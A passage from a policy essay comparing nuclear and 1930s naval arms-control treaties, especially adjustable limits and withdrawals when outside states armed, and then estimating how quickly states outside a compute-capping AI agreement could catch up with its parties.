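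### Equal ceilings, ratios and a freeze

Agreements between Washington and Moscow have generally set the same limits for both sides. Extending equal limits to China would be awkward at any level. A ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would allow China to more than double its present stockpile, and the United States would have to accept two opponents, each allowed as many deployed warheads as it is. A ceiling at China's present total of about 620 warheads would require the United States to give up five-sixths of its stockpile, and Russia slightly more.

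A treaty could instead fix a ratio between the three stockpiles, which are now roughly six American and seven Russian warheads for each Chinese one. Keeping that ratio would suit Washington and Moscow, but China would be agreeing to the inferiority it is spending heavily to end. Freezing warhead numbers at current levels would have the same effect.

Whether a treaty counts warheads or launchers makes a large difference for China. Kimball proposed a freeze on launchers, the silos, submarine tubes, trucks and bombers from which a state delivers its long-range weapons. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, and Britain and France have about 100 between them. China has only a sixth as many warheads as the United States but more than two-thirds as many launchers, so a launcher limit would let it claim near equality. The European Council on Foreign Relations'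 *From declaration to feasibility* discusses a related idea from the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who notes that China is unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills every silo. China might accept that number as a common ceiling because it would not have to give anything up.

For the same reason, the ceiling would do little to ease American worries. China could put several warheads on each missile and reach well over 1,000 warheads without adding a launcher. Checking how many warheads a missile carries requires inspectors, and China has never admitted any to its nuclear bases.

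### Each new member brings a rival

Including China would not settle which states should join. Russia has repeatedly responded to American demands for a three-way treaty by insisting that Britain and France join too, since they are NATO members with about 500 warheads between them. Britain and France have resisted talks outside the existing five-power forum, for much the same reason as China. Yeaw went further in February 2026, saying that all states with nuclear weapons needed to be involved.

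China would then have reason to want India included, since India has about 180 warheads and a disputed border with China. India would be unlikely to accept a limit that left out Pakistan, its other nuclear-armed neighbour, which has about 170. Pakistan has long measured its forces against India's and would resist any ratio that put it permanently behind. Seven states would then be negotiating, which makes 21 pairs, compared with one pair in New START. Many pairs, such as Britain and France, would cause no trouble, but the treaty would have to satisfy all the others.

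Equality also stops working as a principle once states start counting their opponents together. Suppose that the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on as many as the United States and its allies Britain and France combined. Write a for the American number, r for the Russian, c for the Chinese and f for the British and French total. The demands are

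a ≥ r + c and r ≥ a + f.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ c + f, so the demands are compatible only if China, Britain and France have no nuclear weapons. Neither government has stated its position quite so bluntly, and each could settle for less. But if the United States insisted on matching Russia and China combined, Russia could not accept any limit while insisting on matching the United States, Britain and France combined.

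### The empty seats in Vienna

Trump began speaking of "denuclearization" talks with Russia and China in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). His administration pursued them seriously only in 2020, the last year of his first term, as New START neared its original expiry date. His negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, insisted in May that China take part. When American and Russian officials met in Vienna in June, he set out Chinese flags in front of empty seats. China called the gesture "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing".

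Billingslea then negotiated with Russia alone and proposed a one-year freeze on all warheads, including stored and shorter-range ones. Russia accepted the freeze but rejected inspections to verify it, and Trump's term ended without an agreement. Schneider thinks the Americans negotiated well and Putin blocked progress. Kimball thinks the American insistence on including China wasted much of the year. Both views have some support, since Russia refused verification and the United States had left itself only a few months to seek it.

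American and Chinese officials held one round of nuclear talks in Washington in November 2023. China later broke off the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. In January 2026 Trump told The New York Times that he would like China in a new treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". Within a month his officials said that a deal without China was impossible.

Contacts continued quietly through 2026. American officials raised China's build-up and their allegation that China had carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The international monitoring body had detected two very small tremors on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for it to establish their cause. Officials from the five powers met in New York in the week of 5 October, but no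 government described the results.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin talked for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and the nuclear one is two sentences long. The leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

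They did not agree on any limit, negotiations towards one, or a date for the dialogue to begin. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In January 2022 the three countries, with Britain and France, had endorsed the same formula and also declared a wish to work towards disarmament, which the Shenzhen text omits. The five already had a nuclear dialogue, which had met since 2010 without producing any limits.

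Trump told Fox News that morning that he had asked China to stop building, and that the Chinese had asked in return whether he would cut 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, it is the closest anyone has come to making public what China would want in exchange. Such a cut would leave the American stockpile at about 1,700, still nearly three times China's. Trump called deep cuts "a hard thing to do". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the others make deep cuts first. Xi may have been signalling some flexibility or only being polite as host, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported that China still held to the condition. Xi also proposed regular high-level meetings and a channel for communication in a crisis.

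The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control would begin, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. He said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. By December there were still no negotiations in any format, Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He called on all five powers to freeze the size of their forces, and on the United States and Russia to resume talks on a successor to New START.

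The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with an agreement to give notice of missile launches, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The United States and Russia have had one since 1988, and Russia and China have a similar one, but the United States and China have none. China voluntarily notified the United States before it test-fired long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Such an agreement would not restrict weapons, so China could sign it without changing its position on numerical limits.

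## Treaties that held while outside states armed

None of the ABM, INF and New START treaties had an *adjustable limit*, one that the parties could change in response to an outside state's arms buildup without leaving the treaty. Two naval treaties of the 1930s had such limits, and governments used the provisions in both before the Second World War.

### The escalator clause of 1930

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. When the five met in London in 1930 to limit smaller warships too, France and Italy could not settle their differences and stayed out of that part of the agreement. The main limits, in Part III of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, therefore bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. They allowed the United States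 and the Commonwealth 150,000 tons of destroyers each, Japan 105,500 tons, and all three 52,700 tons of submarines each.

Britain worried most about this gap because it had to protect its shipping in the Mediterranean, where France and Italy were rivals. According to *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), a New Zealand Herald editorial written six years later, the three parties added a safeguard, Article 21, as an afterthought, mainly for Britain's sake. It soon became known as the escalator clause.

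To use it, a party had to judge that new construction by a state outside Part III had "materially affected" its national security. It then had to tell the other two parties how much extra tonnage it needed in each category of ship, and why. It could go ahead at once, without their consent. The other two could each make a proportionate increase in the same category, and all three had to consult promptly through their diplomats.

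Article 21, like the later supreme-interests clause, let a party that felt threatened make its own judgement about national security. But a party that used Article 21 stayed in the treaty, and every other limit still applied to it. It could not use the article because a treaty partner was building ships. American officials disagreed about how far its partners could go in response. The navy secretary thought the United States could answer extra British light cruisers with heavy ones, while a senior admiral and one of the senators who had negotiated the treaty thought it could not.

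### Britain's destroyers and Japan's submarines

Britain used the clause in July 1936, less than six months before the treaty expired. It had to reduce its destroyers to 150,000 tons by 31 December and wanted to keep another 40,000 tons of old ones. A minister had told the House of Commons in May that this came to 37 ships (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 May 1936 vol 312 cc1375-6*). The New Zealand Herald noted that European states outside the limits had begun or planned more than 70 submarines, and destroyers were Britain's main defence against them.

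Britain first tried to negotiate the increase amicably. The American government preferred a formal notice under Article 21 and reserved the right to keep extra destroyers of its own, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Britain gave that notice on 15 July, the Hokitika Guardian's *Naval Strength* (1936) reported.

The extra 40,000 tons were 26.7 per cent of Britain's destroyer limit. The United States had the same limit, so it could also keep 40,000 more tons. Japan, whose limit was 105,500 tons, could keep about 28,000 more. Britain's response to a problem in the Mediterranean thus allowed the two other navies, both in the Pacific, 68,000 extra tons between them. The United States announced "very reluctantly" that it would match Britain. The New Zealand Herald suspected that the American and Japanese decisions had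 more to do with the two countries' hostility to each other than with British destroyers.

Japan's response went beyond Article 21, which allowed a proportionate increase only in the category Britain had named. *Old Naval Vessels* reported that Japan proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines to make up its share. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, Bingham told Washington that British officials were not much alarmed by some old submarines, though they could not work out how Japan had arrived at its figures.

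The American government objected to the method. It suggested that Japan itself invoke Article 21 for the submarines, and Japan agreed to do so in December. In a statement attached to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, the American government conceded that Japan was the sole judge of its security but insisted that Article 21 was the only way to raise a limit. Japan got its submarines, and the treaty's procedure remained in place.

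The requirement to point to an outside state's new ships held up less well. In December Britain decided to use the clause again, this time to keep five old cruisers. Announcing the decision, Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the navy, cited "the deterioration of the general international situation" and named no outside navy (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 December 1936 vol 318 cc2632-4*, 1936). Japan likewise justified its submarines by the international situation. It responded to the five British cruisers by keeping one of its own, the 3,120-ton Tsushima, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*.

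All these increases involved old ships the parties would otherwise have scrapped. Hoare assured the Commons that keeping the cruisers would not affect the other parties' building programmes. The clause gave Britain what it needed without breaking the treaty, but it could not keep Japan in the naval treaties. Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty because it wanted a fleet equal to the American and British ones, and no adjustment for French or Italian ships could satisfy that demand. *Naval Freedom* reported that when both treaties expired at the end of 1936, Japan's navy minister welcomed the end of a restriction he considered unjust.

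### The battleship ceiling of 1938

Japan thus became an outside state. The United States, Britain and France had signed a new *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in March 1936, to run until the end of 1942. It limited the size and guns of each type of ship but no longer limited the total size of a navy, an omission that its chief American negotiator regretted (Davis, 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Each party had to give the others details of a new ship at least four months before starting work on it.

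One of the treaty's limits adjusted automatically. The treaty restricted battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the maximum would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington Treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Not all of them accepted it, the State Department told its ambassador in London, so the higher limit applied without anyone having to announce a crisis or accuse another state.

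Battleship tonnage was harder to adjust. Under Article 25, if an outside state authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits, any party could notify the others that it also wished to exceed them, stating by how much and why. The parties then had to consult to try to keep the departures as small as possible. After ninety days, each party was free to exceed the limits unless the parties had agreed otherwise. According to the State Department, the British government feared in 1937 that using the clause would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

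By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building oversized battleships, and one member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, explained that on 5 February the three parties had told Tokyo they would resume their freedom of action unless Japan could show that the reports were unfounded (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8*, 1938). Japan refused to disclose its plans, which American officials saw as a challenge to an unlimited naval race, according to *Details Refused*.

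Japan's refusal to answer did not in itself satisfy Article 25. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*, Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had ordered such a ship. An outside state owes the parties no information, so they may be unable to prove the fact that entitles them to respond. The State Department proposed to argue that Japan's silence left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. The British note invoking Article 25, published in *Navy Strength*, also relied on the reports and Japan's refusal to answer.

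Hull also wanted no upper limit on battleships, and President Roosevelt approved his telegram. The United States had a strong bargaining position because the limit would lapse after ninety days if the talks failed. On 30 June the parties agreed to raise the ceiling to 45,000 tons and keep the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, who now ran the navy, told the Commons that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest on which the parties could agree. He added that Britain did not intend for the present to build anything over 40,000 tons (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2*, 1938).

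The clause therefore kept a common battleship ceiling when the United States had wanted none. The limits on aircraft carriers and submarines did not change, nor did the duty to announce new ships in advance. More states also accepted the higher ceiling. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day, and the Soviet Union did so in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938). Italy, which had stayed outside the main limits of 1930 and had not signed the treaty of 1936, acceded on 2 December, according to the treaty register entry for the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

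But the ceiling had risen by 29 per cent, and the new one did nothing to restrain Japan. The parties had also based the increase on an underestimate of Japan's new battleships. The first of these, the Yamato, begun in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The war that began in September 1939 ended the system after fourteen months under the new ceiling, so nobody knows whether the parties would have raised it again once they learned the ships' true size.

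It also helped that the parties had little to lose by staying. With no cap on numbers, a party worried about Japan could build as many 35,000-ton battleships as it could afford. The arrangement resembles what Finke, writing about limits on training compute, calls a relaxation condition, under which the ceiling rises when a stated condition is met and the agreement continues. The main conditions he considers concern progress in AI safety, whereas the 1936 condition was a rival's shipbuilding.

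### The Soviet statement of May 1972

The Soviet Union later tried to claim an adjustable limit without US agreement. Alongside the ABM Treaty, the two governments signed an Interim Agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Its protocol allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States up to 44. The agreement did not bind Britain and France, American allies that also had missile submarines.

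On 17 May 1972, nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said in a formal statement that his government accepted a combined total of up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies. The United States then had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines with 144 launchers for the allies. That matched Britain's four submarines and the five that France had built or planned, at 16 launchers each. He added that if the allies exceeded the number they had in service or under construction when the agreement was signed, the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase.

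The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied a week later that the United States did not accept these considerations as valid. Semenov repeated the claim on the day of the signing, and Smith rejected it again. A statement that the other party rejects does not change a treaty, so the Soviet limit legally stayed at 62.

Semenov's rule had the same trigger as Article 21, but only the Soviet Union could have used it. Under the 1930 clause, any party could increase its forces, and the others then gained a right to a proportionate increase. The Soviet rule would also have made the US-Soviet balance depend on British and French decisions. Accepting it would have meant counting British and French submarines as part of the American force, which both allies opposed. The outside states that worried the Soviet Union were American allies, so the United States had no reason to help.

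Britain and France did not go beyond nine submarines before the agreement expired in October 1977, and the claim was never tested. The Soviet Union did not use the agreement's supreme-interests clause. Russia's present demand that any three-way nuclear treaty include Britain and France continues the same complaint.

### Years in which nobody left

When outside states armed, the parties usually did nothing about the treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the clearest example. China, the outside state the negotiators had in mind, tested above ground from 1964 until 1980, and France, which also stayed out, did so until 1974. The United States kept a Pacific base ready in case it resumed testing above ground, but none of the three original parties withdrew. They could still test underground, which served most of the same purposes, so under the exit test set out earlier, even a large number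 of Chinese tests gave them little reason to leave.

The ABM Treaty held even after China, which was outside it, acquired the kind of missiles that the United States had once planned to defend against. In September 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a limited nationwide missile defence, chiefly against the missiles China was expected to build. In 1972 the United States gave up nationwide defence by signing the treaty. China deployed its first missile able to reach the whole United States in about 1981, but Presidents Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all kept the treaty.

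China already had missiles of the banned ranges when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987, and it added many more over the nearly 31 years before Trump announced that the United States would leave.

New START's extension in February 2021 is weaker evidence of the same kind. China's stockpile had hardly begun to grow by then, so the extension doesn't show how a government would respond to rapid growth. The Biden administration's later conduct is better evidence. In June 2023, when the growth was obvious, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States did not need more nuclear weapons than all its competitors combined to deter them. He offered talks with Russia on what should follow the treaty. Trump's officials, seeing the same trend, judged the limits irrelevant.

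The years in which these treaties held show that growth in outside arsenals is not enough by itself to end a treaty. There could still be a threshold, though. If leaving becomes worthwhile only once an outside arsenal passes a certain size, we would expect a state to stay for decades and then withdraw, which is roughly what happened with the ABM and INF treaties. A defender of either withdrawal can argue that the earlier presidents were right to stay and that the later one was right to leave.

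### What else changed before each exit

A better test is to look at the months just before a government changed course, when the outside arsenal had little time to grow. The shortest such interval came with New START. The first Trump administration left office on 20 January 2021 without extending the treaty, and the Biden administration extended it for five years within two weeks, while China's arsenal stayed the same.

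George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would quit the ABM Treaty fifteen months after Clinton decided to leave missile defence to his successor. North Korea kept to its halt on flight tests throughout. Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty ten months after his administration set out a plan to press Russia back into compliance. China was adding missiles in those months, but no estimate from the time suggests an increase large enough to explain the change. In all three cases, the government's assessment of the treaty changed much faster than the arsenals it was supposed to depend on.

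New officials are part of the explanation. John Bolton, one of the treaties' strongest opponents, held a senior post before both the ABM and INF withdrawals, as the State Department's under secretary for arms control in 2001 and as national security adviser in 2018. His influence is easy to overrate, because presidents who want to leave treaties tend to hire people who agree with them. He had also been out of government for more than six years when New START expired. All three treaties ended under Republican presidents, but Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, so party alone does not explain the endings either.

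A violation by a treaty partner is also not enough by itself to end a treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted this and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, though Reagan wanted a missile shield and some of his officials strongly disliked the treaty. The INF Treaty also lasted for years despite Russia's banned cruise missile.

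Both withdrawals came when the United States had a weapon nearly ready to build or test: the Alaskan interceptors in 2002 and a ground-launched cruise missile in 2019. Reagan's shield was still a research programme with nothing to deploy, so by leaving in the 1980s the United States would have lost Soviet restraint and gained very little. This fits the exit test, under which harm from an outside arsenal counts only if the banned weapon could reduce it. But the timing is not independent evidence for the test, since a government that intends to leave a treaty will also fund the weapon it plans to build afterwards.

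### The cases side by side

The table lists the treaties discussed so far in which a few states accepted limits while at least one outside state armed. The substitutes include permitted tests as well as permitted weapons.

| Treaty and limit | Outside states | Partner's conduct | Substitutes | Remedy tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1930: tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | France, Italy | Mostly complied; Japan wanted equality | Partial | Escalator clause, used in 1936 | Expired on schedule in 1936 |
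| London, 1936: size and guns of each ship | Japan; Italy until 1938 | Cooperated on the new ceiling | Good: no cap on numbers | Ceiling raised to 45,000 tons | Held until war in 1939 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963: tests above ground | China, France | Largely complied | Good: underground tests | None | Still in force |
| Interim Agreement, 1972: missile launchers | Britain, France, China | Broadly complied | Good: more warheads per missile, bombers | Soviet claim to extra submarines, rejected | Ran its five years |
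| ABM, 1972: missile defences | China, North Korea, Iran | No violation alleged at exit | Poor for defending the whole country | Amendment, refused in 2000 | United States left in 2002 |
| INF, 1987: land-based missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | China and others | Russia cheated | Disputed: ships and aircraft | Appeal to other states to join, 2007 | United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010: deployed long-range warheads and launchers | China | Russia suspended participation in 2023 | Partial: shorter-range weapons | Demand that China join | Expired in 2026 |

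Neither of the two treaties with an escalator clause ended because a party left over an outside state's weapons, whereas three of the other five ended with an American government citing such weapons. This is only weak evidence for adjustable limits. If the clauses had no effect and four of the seven treaties were always going to avoid ending this way, the chance that both treaties with a clause would be among those four is (4/7) × (3/6), or about 29 per cent.

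The seven cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The United States ended or declined to extend all three of the later treaties, under Republican presidents who shared some advisers. The naval clauses were in force only briefly, and the first was not used until its treaty was about to expire. One could reasonably count the 1930 treaty as a failure, because Japan left the naval treaty system.

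The outside states armed in all of these cases, so the table cannot show what would have happened if they had not. It also omits agreements that governments never reached, and a list of withdrawals does not show how an outside state can weaken a treaty before anyone signs it. France and Italy kept their smaller warships out of the main limits of 1930, and the powers that met in London in 1936 gave up limiting total tonnage when Japan would not take part.

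## How fast outside states could catch up with a limit on AI

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years while outside states slowly built missiles. An agreement to limit AI would probably have much less time, because the countries chasing the leader are only months behind it. The *catch-up time* is how long an outside state needs to reach the level where the parties stopped. For AI, it depends on both what the agreement limits and how strong the outside states are.

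### Compute, algorithms and open weights

Most proposed limits on AI cap *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model on text and other data, because a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips and is therefore hard to hide. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that in 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its Qwen3 model. It estimates, with much less confidence, that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

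*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, due to better methods or data. If training a model takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year and the requirement falls by two-thirds, a developer could train an equally capable model next year with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the requirement falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. A cap on compute does not stop this, so AI systems would keep improving under the cap, as Finke acknowledges.

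An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model or train it further, and the developer can't take it back. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private and sell access.

### Who would be outside

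The United States and China might limit AI together and leave out everyone else, including Europe, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea (a US-China agreement). Or the United States and its allies might limit AI without China (an allied agreement).

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the United States' share of the world's frontier AI computing power at 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent, the European Union's at less than 5 per cent and all other countries' at about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, leaving 18 per cent elsewhere. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent chips remotely, so the country that hosts them may not be the one that uses them. Chinese companies rent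 many chips in Malaysia and Singapore, so China probably uses more than 10 per cent of the total and countries other than the United States and China less than 18 per cent.

Estimates of the American lead over China in computing power vary widely. MUFG's figures for each country's share imply that the United States has five times as much as China, and Epoch's imply seven times. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also writes about AI risk, puts the ratio at sixteen. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

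American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models, according to Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. France has Mistral, the United Arab Emirates has the Falcon models and South Korea has LG's Exaone models, but it is hard to say how far behind the frontier they are. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one number. American models had passed that score in September 2024, so Mistral's model was about eight months behind. Mistral has since released newer models.

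| Group | Share of AI compute | Leading models | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 to 75% | Claude Fable 5.2 | None |
| China | 10 to 15% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | About 7 months on average |
| European Union | Under 5% | Mistral's models | About 8 months in May 2025 |
| All other states | 5% or more | Falcon, Exaone | No good estimate |
| Open-weight models | Open to any state with the hardware | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

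The last row matters to every outside state, because even a country with no serious AI developer of its own can download a model that is a few months behind the best American ones.

### How far behind is China?

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch index since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar gaps in 2026, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On cyber tasks it matched an American model only four months older.

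In July 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to have closed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and trailed only the newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By the end of November the gap had widened again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. He reported that the gap might grow to nine months as the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and copy American models.

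The Stanford AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a small difference in scores can represent many months of work, especially on a test where both models already answer most questions correctly. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the companies that host open models for private testing can run them badly.

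A follower's lag in months can also differ from the time it needs to catch up. The analyst who writes as scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, and 8 index points below them. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A follower improving at that pace would need nearly seven months to reach the leaders' present level.

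### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the parties stop and an outside state keeps going. Let q be the outside state's training compute as a share of what the agreement permits, and g the factor by which it multiplies that compute each year. Let a be the yearly factor by which its algorithms gain on the parties', so that a is 1 if both improve equally fast. The outside state has to multiply its effective compute by 1/q to draw level, and each year it multiplies it by g × a. The catch-up time in years is

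T = ln(1/q) / (ln g + ln a),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an outside state trains its models with 1/100 of the permitted compute and triples that amount every year. Tripling is ambitious but possible, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year.

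If the agreement caps only compute and better algorithms spread to everyone, then a = 1 and the outside state catches up in ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years. The speed of algorithmic progress doesn't affect this time, because both sides gain equally from it.

An outside state catches up faster if the parties freeze capability itself, for example by restricting research as well as compute, because its algorithms then gain on theirs every year. If the outside state's algorithms improve threefold a year, the catch-up time falls to ln 100 / ln 9 = 2.1 years, half the time it takes when the parties limit only compute.

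Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 60 per year. The highest is from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, also on LessWrong. A critic replied that the result depends mostly on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the critic expected a figure close to earlier estimates. The table gives the catch-up time in years for an outside state that starts with 1/100 of the permitted compute.

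| Outside state's compute | Algorithms shared equally (a = 1) | Gains 3× a year | Gains 10× a year | Gains 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not grow | Never | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Doubles each year | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Triples each year | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The estimate of sixty is defensible because an outside state only has to match a level that others have already reached, which is usually much easier than getting there first. But all these estimates come from years when the leaders were advancing quickly and producing ideas that others could copy. An outside state working alone would probably improve more slowly, so the columns for three and ten are better guides than the last one.

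Under a compute cap, the outside state could also fall behind on algorithms if the parties' companies keep their methods secret. Suppose its algorithms improve twofold a year while the companies' improve threefold. Then a is 2/3, and the outside state needs 6.6 years to catch up even if its compute triples every year.

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China's sixteenfold shortage of compute should by itself leave it about 13 months behind. That fits the formula if effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a state starting at 1/100 would need 1.8 years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) made rough estimates of similar size by judgement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They thought that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that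 a US-China agreement not enforced elsewhere would fail when the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.

The formula assumes that both sides start with equally good algorithms, which may not be true. If Epoch's estimates are right, Qwen3 used about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. By the formula, it should have been a year or two behind, but it came out the same month and scored 145.3 on the Epoch index to Grok 4's 147.4, a difference within the margin of error. Alibaba evidently got far more out of each FLOP, perhaps partly by learning from American models.

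A low cap also makes it cheap for outside states to train at the scale the parties are allowed. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than Alibaba used for Qwen3. If only the United States and its allies accepted that limit, China would already be above it. Smaller states could reach it too. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at a third of that speed, would perform 10²⁴ operations in five weeks. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about 30 million dollars. The parties would still have the stronger models they had trained before the agreement.

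### What would speed up catching up

Published weights help outside states most at the start. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Open models are already dangerous in some uses. In October 2026 Epoch researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models need about half as long to catch up in each new generation, because their developers can copy what the leaders have worked out.

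Under an allied agreement, China could go on publishing model weights, and every other outside state would advance with it. A US-China agreement would bind the companies that publish the strongest open models, so the two governments could stop new releases, though not recall old ones. An outside state would then have a good model to build on but would have to pay for the rest of the training, which is a growing part of the total. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback, used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 per cent by late 2026.

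Outside developers can also learn from a stronger closed model without having its weights. They ask it many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called *distillation*. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's model Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

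*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes how much distillation matters. It accepts that training on a stronger model's output is a cheap way to get a new model started, but argues that Chinese companies would keep progressing if they lost access to American models. If distillation accounts for half of the gap that China has closed, cutting off access under an allied agreement could lengthen China's catch-up time from about six months to about thirteen. If it accounts for little, the Americans would gain only a few weeks.

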